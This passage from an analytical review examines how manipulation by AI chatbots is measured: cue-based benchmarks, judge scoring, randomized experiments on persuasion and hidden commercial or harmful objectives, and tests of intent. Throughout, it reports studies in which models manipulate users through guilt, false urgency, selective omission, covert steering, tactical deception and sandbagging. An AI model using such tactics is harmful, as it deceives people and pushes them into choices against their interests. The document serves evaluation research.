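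Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's refusals don't predict how it will behave once it accepts a task. This is plausible, but they scored each model only on the tasks it had accepted, so the models' scores don't all cover the same tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge. The results for neutral goals are easier to interpret. When the researchers told Claude about the target's vulnerabilities, its average score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its average for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. Pressures such as time limits and penalties had a smaller effect, raising GPT-4o's average across all strategies from 0.24 to 0.29.

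CogManip covers more everyday situations, including emotional support, shopping and life planning. The chatbot receives an objective that the user can't see, and GPT-4o plays the user for four turns. A separate GPT-4o judge scores each of 15 strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. Yue and colleagues compare CogManip with ChatbotManip, a 2025 dataset by Contro and colleagues that covers eight strategies in four everyday scenarios.

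Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged more than 30 points on CogManip. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it was one of the most capable models in the test, which suggests that more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative. The crudest strategies, such as flatly denying facts, never appeared in 13,000 conversations. Confusing language tended to come early, invented facts and false authority in the middle, and emotional pressure towards the end. A judge assessing one reply at a time could miss this build-up.

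CogManip, however, uses more than wording. The tested models write out private reasoning before each reply, and the judge sees this too. If an assistant wrote "recommend the Brook, since we earn commission on it" and then sent message B, the judge would have a good chance of catching it, unlike an outsider with only the chat log.

The judge may also mistake caution for manipulation. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy, its scores fell by 1.41 points for encouraging dependency and 1.03 for emotional blackmail. But its scores for obfuscation, tactical deception and "strategic sandbagging" (which includes feigning weakness) rose. They suggest that the model may have been phrasing things more carefully. If so, part of a model's total score comes from hedging. This matters because tactical deception and sandbagging were among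 the three most common strategies across all the models.

Commercial apps provide a check on these simulations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that human raters found emotional manipulation in 37.4% of companion chatbots' replies to users who said goodbye. That is the average across five apps, which ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common kind of manipulation suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it would lower the average to about 31%. The rate for whole conversations could be much lower, because companies have the most to gain from keeping users when they are about to leave.

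All these figures depend heavily on the test. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, and seven different models came first. For the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Most of these tests measure whether a simulated listener gives way or how persuasive a text seems, not how many cues it contains. But Dementaviciute and colleagues also describe a study closer to cue counting, in which Zaman and colleagues compared how often six models manipulated in six settings. The average correlation there was about 0.06.

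Refusals explain some of the disagreement, because a model can score low on a manipulation test by being unwilling to manipulate rather than by being bad at it. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation, where it declined most of the work. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to argue for false claims, it corrected them in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs where it argued as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all models.

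### Where a "probability" comes from

For a single message, software can produce an "80% probability of manipulation" in four main ways, and they mean different things.

A trained classifier computes a raw score z for each text, which can be any number, and converts it to a value between 0 and 1, often with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A raw score of about 1.39 gives 0.8, or 80%. During training, the classifier adjusts its calculations so that these values fit the labels. It may fit the training examples too closely and then give new texts values that are too close to 0 or 1.

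A classifier that is well calibrated on its own dataset can be badly wrong where manipulation is rarer. About 70% of MentalManip's dialogues are manipulative, which is odds of 2.38 to 1. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the wording has multiplied the odds by about 1.7. If a platform receives the same kinds of dialogue but only one in a hundred is manipulative, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 1.7 gives a probability of about 1.7%. The score will still be 80%, because it depends only on the text.

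An LLM judge can also provide a score. A language model generates text by giving a probability to every word, or part of a word, that might come next. Researchers can ask the model whether a message is manipulative and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as the answer. If "yes" gets 0.60 and "no" gets 0.15, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 80%.

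A judge model's score is the probability that it will answer a particular question with a particular word. Rephrasing the question can change the score even though the message stays the same. The training that makes chatbots more helpful can also distort it. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, its answer usually follows from that reasoning, so the probability ends up near 0 or 1 even when the case is debatable.

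Researchers can also ask the judge to state its confidence in words, such as "I am 80% sure". The model generates this number in the same way as the rest of its answer. The number may partly reflect the model's uncertainty, but it may also reflect how much more often people write "80%" than "83%". This process doesn't check the stated figure against how often the judge is right.

Scores for the intensity of manipulation are easy to confuse with the probability that it is present. An 8 out of 10 for emotional blackmail on CogManip means strong blackmail, not an 80% chance of blackmail. PersuSafety's scale mixes the two. A 0 means that the strategy is absent, a 1 that the case is ambiguous or the judge is not confident, and a 2 that there is clear evidence of the strategy. An average of 1 could therefore come from a model whose conversations were all uncertain cases, or from one that clearly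 used the strategy in half of its conversations and not at all in the rest.

The remaining method is to ask the same judge repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers, and use the percentage of "yes" answers as the score. This measures how consistent the judge is. A judge that always mistakes frightening warnings for manipulation would give message C a score of 100%. The score also depends on how much randomness the researchers allow. Yue and colleagues kept the randomness low for their judge, which is sensible for reproducible scores, but a judge set up like this would give nearly the same answer every time.

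Using several different judges helps a little. Kran and colleagues used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges, partly to guard against bias. They found signs that, when checking for bias in favour of a company's products, Google's judge was more lenient than the others towards Google's models. Different judges can still make the same mistake, particularly if they follow the same instructions, so a two-to-one vote doesn't mean the majority has a 67% chance of being right.

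These scores can still be useful for ranking messages roughly from least to most suspicious, even if a score of 80% doesn't mean an 80% chance that the message is manipulative. To find out what a score does mean, evaluators have to compare the scores with reference labels from the setting where they will be used.

### Google DeepMind's eight cues

Akbulut and colleagues had their judge mark each cue as present or absent in a reply, rather than give a probability. They chose the eight cues from a longer list after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. They had tested the judge on public policy, and they then ran it on all of Gemini 3 Pro's replies to participants in the experiments on that subject.

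When the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use manipulative cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they kept the goal but dropped that instruction, and told the model not to deceive people or invent misinformation, 8.8% did. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning". The lower figure is arguably more worrying, because many operators might write similar instructions without considering them manipulative. But it isn't a rate for ordinary use, since the researchers had still told the model to win people over to one side.

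In simulated conversations, 1.9% of the model's replies contained a cue when its task was simply to help the user reach a decision. The rate was 64.5% with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% with only a covert goal, both much higher than with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated users behave differently. The conditions ranked in the same order as with real people, so simulations may be good enough for comparing instructions. They look less reliable for estimating how often real users would encounter a cue, which is a reason for caution about the absolute scores from PersuSafety and CogManip.

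The table applies the eight cues to the three test messages, using shortened versions of Akbulut and colleagues' definitions.

| Cue | Message A: guilt and a false deadline | Message B: true but selective | Message C: accurate fraud warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt: making people feel that they have acted badly, or are doing so by not acting | Yes | No | No |
| Fear: exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones | Possibly: it hints that the water is unsafe | No | No, but a judge can't tell this from the text |
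| False urgency or scarcity: pressing people to act by stressing limited time or supply | Yes | No | No |
| False promises: offering a reward that is very unlikely to materialise | No | No: the guarantee is real | No |
| Doubt in one's environment: questioning information from other people or institutions | No | No | Possibly: it tells customers to distrust callers |
| Doubt in one's own perception: questioning people's memory, abilities or point of view | No | No | No |
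| Othering and maligning: attributing bad qualities to an out-group or blaming it unfairly | No | No | No: the criminals deserve the blame |
| Social conformity: pressing people to follow a group's norms | No | No | No |

The definition of false urgency doesn't require the deadline to be false. A judge could flag "This price ends at midnight" without knowing anything about the shop's prices, which makes the cue easy to apply. But the judge would also flag that message from an honest shop whose sale did end that night.

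The definition of fear depends on the facts. Message C doesn't exaggerate, so a judge who knew about the fraud shouldn't mark it for fear. A judge with only the text sees criminals, lost life savings and an instruction to hang up, and has to guess whether the danger is real. The bank also gives its customers a reason to doubt what callers tell them. This fits the definition of doubt in one's environment quite well, since that definition makes no exception for justified doubts. A strict judge could therefore find both fear and doubt in a message that might save someone's money.

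Message B has none of the eight cues. A developer who trained a model only to avoid these cues would discourage message A but not message B. Adding "leaves out relevant facts" to the list wouldn't help a judge that sees only the reply, because neither the cheaper filter nor the commission appears in it.

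## Measuring manipulation by its effect on people

Akbulut and colleagues chose the eight cues, but they don't think counting cues is enough. They regard manipulation as something that happens between two parties, because an attempt succeeds only if a person changes their mind. A language model playing the customer can only approximate a person's response. On this view, finding out whether message B steers buyers towards the Brook means showing it to some buyers and not to others.

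Barnhill's definition, which counts only influence that succeeds, supports measuring manipulation by its effect. So does Article 5 of the AI Act, which applies only if people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Nobody can observe what a particular person would have done without the message, but an experiment can estimate this for a group.

### Random assignment, belief shift and odds ratios

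People who choose to ask a chatbot about investing probably differ from people who don't, so researchers would learn little about the chatbot by comparing the two groups. Instead, they decide at random who talks to the chatbot. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the conversation is the likely cause.

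Researchers usually measure belief shift, which is a person's rating of a statement after the conversation minus their rating before it. Someone who moves from 40 to 55 on a scale from 0 to 100 has a shift of +15. Ratings change even when nobody is trying to change them, because people reconsider or put the slider in a slightly different place. If people who talked to the chatbot shift by 12 points on average and a control group shifts by 4, the conversation accounts for 8 points.

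For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone signed a petition, many researchers report an odds ratio. Suppose 30 of 100 people sign after talking to a chatbot, and 20 of 100 sign in the control group. The odds are the number who signed divided by the number who didn't, which gives 30/70, or about 0.43, for the chatbot group and 20/80, or 0.25, for the control group. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or about 1.71, where 1 would mean no difference. This ratio can make the effect sound larger than it is. Here the chatbot group was only 1.5 times as likely to sign, a gap of 10 percentage points.

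With so few people, chance could easily produce a gap this large. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from about 0.9 to 3.3, so it includes 1. With 300 of 1,000 and 200 of 1,000, the ratio would still be 1.71, but the interval would narrow to between about 1.4 and 2.1.

### Nine experiments in three countries

The nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues covered public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of flip cards, and the rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. About half of those who talked to the model got the version instructed to use manipulative cues, and the others got the version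 with only a covert goal.

The flip cards were also one-sided, so the results show how much the model added to a few written arguments for the same side, not its total effect.

In the policy experiments, participants considered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two nutritional supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to have side effects.

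Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change in two ways, depending on participants' starting views. Participants who were neutral or already leaned towards the model's position counted as having "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Those who began on the other side counted as having "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. All participants could then sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and could commit part of a bonus by donating it to a campaign group, investing it or exchanging it for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

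The table gives odds ratios relative to the flip cards. In each cell, the first number is for the model instructed to manipulate, and the second is for the model given only the covert goal. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Flipped belief | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
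| Signed a petition or sought advice | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model was most influential in finance. Among participants who initially preferred the other fund to the one the model promoted, 65% switched after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. Beliefs generally changed more than behaviour. The only clear effect on money was also in finance, where 62% of people who talked to the manipulative version risked some of their bonus, compared with 52% of the card readers. They invested in their own final plan, whichever fund it favoured, so this outcome reflects their confidence in the plan, not whether they chose the fund the model promoted.

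In health, the model with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. The cards were also unusually effective in health, where the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. They strengthened the beliefs of 58% of the relevant participants, compared with 17% in finance. The manipulative version of the model strengthened beliefs more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%), even though the odds ratio was far higher in finance. A developer who reported only odds ratios could therefore make a model look harmless by comparing it with very persuasive written material.

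The instructions to manipulate affected the model's wording more than they affected people. In the policy experiments, they more than tripled the share of replies containing a cue. But across all three domains, the two versions of the model differed significantly on only three of the 12 outcomes, which were strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health.

Results differed between countries on all 12 outcomes. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. In the policy and health experiments, for example, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to take action or commit money. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model in the places where people will use it. This is sensible advice, but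 the comparisons pooled people who had talked to the model with people who had only read the cards. They show that responses to the tasks differed by country, but they don't show that the model was more influential in one country than in another.

### Advisers with hidden objectives

Reasonable people could have chosen either fund in these experiments, whereas each decision in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had a best answer. Its 233 participants worked through either three financial scenarios, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or three emotional ones, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario described a user's needs and offered four options, one suitable and three harmful. The harmful fitness trackers included one that might not exist, one that was over budget and one with a subscription that would cost more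 in the long run.

Participants discussed the options with one of three versions of GPT-4o. A neutral version tried to help them. A manipulative version had the hidden objective of steering them towards a particular harmful option and earned points for success. A "strategy-enhanced" version had the same objective and a list of established psychological tactics.

In the emotional scenarios, participants shifted to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative version, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. For the financial scenarios, the rates are 61.4% and 28.3% in the results section but 62.3% and 35.8% in the abstract, a large gap either way. Adding the list of tactics to the manipulative version made almost no difference, with harmful shifts in 41.5% of emotional cases and 59.6% of financial ones. Participants also improved their choices less often with the manipulative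 versions. In the financial scenarios, they switched to the best option in about 5% of cases with either manipulative version, compared with 31.7% with the neutral one.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective alone is enough to influence decisions. But they also instructed their manipulative version to consider the participant's vulnerabilities before replying. They didn't test a version that openly recommended the same harmful option, so it is unclear how much the concealment contributed. And participants were choosing for an imaginary user, so a bad decision had no consequences for them.

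Most participants seem not to have noticed the steering. The researchers didn't ask about ulterior motives, but in the financial scenarios 13.2% of people with the manipulative version mentioned them, as did 28.9% of those with the strategy-enhanced version. Nobody with the neutral version did. The tactics therefore seem to have made people more suspicious without making the adviser more effective. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% mentioned ulterior motives with any version.

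In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) let people discuss questions closer to their own lives. For their PUPPET dataset, 1,035 people in the US and UK each picked an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o. For some participants, the chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, such as promoting risky investments; for others it had a prosocial one, and for the rest it had none. In half of the six conditions, it also used the participant's personal profile.

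Participants' beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points out of 100, counting movement in either direction. If half of a group rises by 10 points and the other half falls by 10, the average by this measure is 10 points, although the net shift is zero. The standardised effect that Shen and colleagues report suggests a net shift of only about 3 points across all the conditions. The harmful incentives roughly doubled the odds of someone moving towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01), which is a more useful result than the average movement. A smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced shifts of about the same size.

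The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues came closer to real life because participants chose a real book that they could keep. One chatbot in the experiment put sponsored titles at the top of its list but described them neutrally. With this chatbot, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly more than the 22.4% with the ordinary search page. The jump to 61.2% therefore came from the instruction to persuade, not from the chat format. Results were similar for all five models that the researchers tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

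Only a minority of people noticed any bias in the persuasive chatbot, but about 80% of the books they named as promoted were in fact sponsored. This suggests that people can recognise the steering if they think to look for it, and that most people don't think to look.

### Paid conversations and everyday use

Experiments like these can make AI look extremely persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most demanding comparisons with human experts, in which the UK AI Security Institute took part. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, while a control group chatted about something non-political.

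The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had paid preparation time and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversations did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. AI also outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary online workers by 8.2. After talking to AI, people donated 21.3 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the control group did. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased donations by 6.6 points over the control group.

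AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still detectable.

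Researchers paid people to have all these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for a chance to persuade. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. One group then spent eight weeks using a version instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

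In the study by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts equal about 0.05 and 0.49 points on a five-point scale. When the study treated one of its questions as an imaginary referendum, stealth persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation moved it by 21. Both stealth effects are uncertain. The confidence interval for the attitude shift only just reaches zero, but the one for the referendum runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

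The stealth effect was small partly because many people never received the message. Four in ten people in the stealth group never had a conversation in which basic income came up, even though the researchers paid them to use the chatbot and added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached, assuming the instruction had no effect on the others. This is still less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

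The stealth chatbot also argued more weakly when it did bring up basic income. A stealth conversation typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an overt one. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a similar hidden instruction to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a smaller effect remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion seems to work better when the conversation is about the subject being promoted.

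People in the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, since a company that wanted a larger effect would have to argue more openly and would risk losing users.

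This conclusion is convincing for politics but doesn't transfer easily to shopping. Someone who asks which water filter to buy has already raised the subject, so an assistant that earns a commission can try to influence the choice in every such conversation. The bookshop chatbot had the same opportunity. The field experiment also tested a deliberately restrained instruction on one issue, and participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. A company could train a model to persuade, which might have a larger effect than changing its instructions.

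### Telling manipulation from good argument

Random assignment can show that a conversation changed someone's mind, but not whether it informed or tricked them. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy". They suggest that the effects in finance may have been large partly because a conversation helped people understand the technical details better than flip cards did.

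The comparison with expert persuaders has the same ambiguity. Persuasiveness was closely correlated with the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, which could describe an excellent teacher or someone who overwhelms a listener with plausible assertions. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

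#### Requiring the truth

One way to separate the two kinds of influence is to make the persuader tell the truth and measure how much of the effect remains. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI can promote conspiracy theories as well as debunk them. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting them. The influence that disappeared presumably depended on inaccurate claims. Later corrections could also reverse the false beliefs, which suggests that people could still respond to evidence.

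This test suits conspiracy theories because it is hard to argue for one without saying something false. Persuaders on other topics have plenty of true material to choose from. In the finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the version with only a covert goal, which was instructed not to deceive people, still got 62% of those who preferred the other fund to switch, compared with 65% for the version instructed to manipulate. The researchers did not check every statement, so some may have been false. But a truth constraint would not change message B, because every statement in it is already true.

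#### Comparing chatbots with citizens' discussions

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compare a model's influence with that of deliberative polling, a process they consider fair. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their views on some policies, read balanced briefing material, discuss the policies in small groups, question competing experts, and then give their views again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that if a chatbot changes opinions in similar ways, this is some reason to think its influence is benign. The idea is attractive because people who disagree about a policy may still agree on a fair way to make up their minds about it.

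The researchers used 65 proposals from four earlier US polls, on subjects such as tax, energy and AI chatbots. Each of 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models, none of which had instructions to persuade. About three quarters discussed the proposals and the rest discussed travel. Among those who discussed the proposals, the average shifts were positively correlated with the shifts in the polls. The researchers found no evidence of a correlation among those who discussed travel, so the content of the conversations seems to have mattered.

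The match was incomplete, because the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed in the polls, by an average of 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but not after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more inclined than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, though they did not test this explanation.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot can also move people in the same direction as a poll but by different means. A chatbot that used guilt and invented statistics to promote the proposals that gained support in the polls would score well. Another might score badly because it supplied an important fact that the briefing material left out. In the field experiment on basic income, the chatbot argued for the policy with opponents and against it with supporters. One of the polls covered a similar proposal, for cash grants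 of $1,000 a month. Whichever way opinion moved in that poll, the chatbot would have been pushing some people the same way and others the opposite way.

The benchmark is therefore better at detecting an overall slant in a model than at judging a particular conversation. It also needs a recent poll of citizens who have deliberated on the same question, and such a poll is unlikely to be held soon on a topic like water filters. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the benchmark.

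#### Asking whether people ended up worse off

Another test is whether the influence led people to act against their own interests. This test fits Barnhill's definition and the AI Act's focus on harm, and Sabour and colleagues designed their experiment around it. If someone with a fixed budget decides to buy a fitness tracker that exceeds it, good arguments are unlikely to be the reason.

The test depends on researchers knowing what is good for people, which is easier to judge for financial decisions than for emotional ones. Sabour and colleagues classed emotional venting as a harmful response to problems because venting, as they defined it, involved no reflection or attempt to solve anything. Some of the beliefs that the chatbots promoted in PUPPET are quite defensible, such as the belief that AI tools can help people learn. People also make poor choices after honest advice. Even with the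 neutral adviser, participants shifted to a harmful option in more than a quarter of the financial cases.

Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued their chosen book by offering each participant $1 in place of it. Roughly a third kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups, so people the chatbot had steered apparently valued their books as much as anyone else did. The researchers then revealed which titles were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbots had tried to persuade them, compared with about 1 point in the search group. Most people who had chosen the book over the money did so again, and some of those who changed their minds may have been annoyed at being tricked rather than disappointed with the book.

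If a manipulator can lead someone to a good choice, as several of the philosophers' definitions allow, then harm is a poor test of manipulation.

#### Changing which option the persuader favours

The bookshop experiment offers a more promising test because its sponsored titles were a random fifth of the catalogue. A chatbot that recommended books on their merits would have led only about 20% of people to a sponsored title, but the actual figure was 61.2%.

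This design shows that people's choices followed the sponsorship rather than the merits of the books, which comes close to what Klenk means by carelessness about reasons. It doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly. Debaters who are assigned a side may still use sound arguments, and an audience that knows the side was assigned can allow for that. Most of the people choosing books couldn't make that allowance because they didn't know about the sponsorship.

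An evaluator could test the assistant behind message B in the same way, by randomly changing which filter earns the commission. If sales shift toward whichever filter earns it, the assistant is steering buyers, even if every sentence it writes is true. However, the evaluator would have to know about the commission and be able to change it.

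## Measuring manipulation by the system's hidden aim

The main argument for measuring hidden aims is that the text of message B omits the decisive facts, which are the commission and the cheaper filter. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which someone who wants to stop you from boarding a plane tells you about real recent crashes.

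Advertising rules follow similar reasoning. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) cites guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission that emphasises disclosure where a commercial relationship may affect how consumers interpret a recommendation. A shop can label a sponsored search result because it is a separate item, but sponsorship can affect which products a chatbot includes in its answer and how it describes them, so there may be no separate item to label.

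### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues are mainly interested in systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They find that notions of manipulation depend on four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine these into a single definition, and they describe difficulties in measuring each.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path runs from the system's output, through the user's beliefs or behaviour, to the reward. The commission on the Brook goes to the operator, so it does not by itself give the assistant an incentive, but the assistant would have one if the developer trained it to increase sales. Even then, the assistant might never learn to act on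 the incentive, perhaps because training was too short. A system can also manipulate people without such an incentive, by imitating manipulative text in its training data.

Carroll and colleagues define a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and doesn't excuse its designers. A definition of manipulation that left out intent would be too broad, since it would include a system that produced a manipulative message once by chance while trying out different behaviours.

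Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask participants whether they noticed any such attempt, but people may be mistaken, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. People can also miss influence that the seller has disclosed. In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues scored how accurately participants identified the promoted books, giving zero to anyone who noticed no bias. The average score was 17.9% with the persuasive chatbot, and it rose only to 35.1% when a label and a warning disclosed the promotion.

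To measure harm, researchers must decide how the person would have fared without the influence and which changes are bad, and people disagree about both. Some have proposed avoiding this problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn.

### What a trained system could intend

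Intent is the dimension closest to a hidden aim, and for a language model it can mean several things, the simplest of which is an instruction. If the system prompt tells the assistant to favour the Brook and not mention the commission, the aim is written down and belongs to the operator. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compares this to giving someone a misleading script to read aloud, where the reader may deceive the listener but the strategy comes from the script.

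Intent can also refer to what training has rewarded. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for sales, and replies that omit cheaper products lead to more sales. The assistant may learn to omit those products even though nobody told it to. It might do this in every conversation without working out what each customer will believe.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, separate such habits from planning using a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators passively, through the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, which is conditioned deception. A poker player's bluff is tactical, because the player acts on an expectation of what the opponent will think. One way to investigate the dog is to see whether it keeps whining when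 its owner is clearly sceptical. If it does, habit is the more likely explanation.

In the most demanding sense of intent, a system intends to influence the user if its behaviour depends on whether it influences them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

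For message B, the other action is a full comparison that includes the cheaper filter. Suppose the buyer were certain to choose the Brook even after reading the comparison. If the assistant would then have no preference between the two messages, it left out the cheaper filter to sell the Brook. If it would still prefer the short message, it may just favour short answers.

This test identifies an intention to influence, which alone is not manipulation. The bank that sends message C also intends to change what its customers do, and it would not need to send the warning if they were certain to hang up anyway. An evaluator still has to establish that the aim was hidden and decide whether hiding it mattered.

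### Instructions and commercial arrangements

A system prompt is the most direct evidence of an instructed aim. A commission agreement is weaker evidence because it shows that the operator had a motive, but not that they acted on it. Outsiders rarely see either, and Salvi and colleagues observe that these systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs.

Knowing the system's instructions isn't enough to tell whether a particular reply carries them out. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated an experiment in which the system prompt gently hinted that a flight was sponsored. The flight cost about twice as much as the alternative. Ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, recommended it 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. An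 auditor who read only the system prompt would have judged all these conversations the same way.

Maier and colleagues also found three previously unnoticed errors in their own implementation, each of which had shifted a reported rate by tens of percentage points, so access to the prompt doesn't make the counting reliable. A prompt without any commercial instruction also doesn't rule out a hidden aim, because the assistant may have learned to favour certain products in training.

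### The same system with and without a goal

Comparing a system's behaviour with and without a goal shows whether the goal makes a difference, as the instruction to promote sponsored titles did in the bookshop experiment. However, this comparison only shows an effect across a group of conversations. It cannot identify which customers were influenced, because some in the promotional condition would have picked the same book anyway.

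A single reply is poor evidence of an aim because chance can produce one that looks deliberate. Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The system will trade and then deny it a quarter of the time, although nothing in it connects the denial to the trade. To address this, evaluators can check whether the system prefers a false statement specifically when it brings an advantage.

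An evaluator could test the shopping assistant in a similar way. The customer would be undecided in some conversations. In others, the customer would have already bought the Brook, with no right to return it, and would ask how it compares with the alternatives. If the assistant mentions the cheaper filter only to customers who have already bought the Brook, it probably leaves the filter out of the other conversations to make the sale. If it never mentions the filter, it may have learned to leave it out regardless of the sale, or it may lack information about it.

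The results would still need careful interpretation. A considerate assistant might avoid making a customer regret a final purchase, which would hide the pattern. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural definition matches one based on the agent's beliefs and goals only if two conditions hold. The agent must choose optimally across a wide range of changed circumstances, and it must change its behaviour only to gain something. Language models often violate the second condition by changing their answers for trivial reasons, such as the phrasing of a question.

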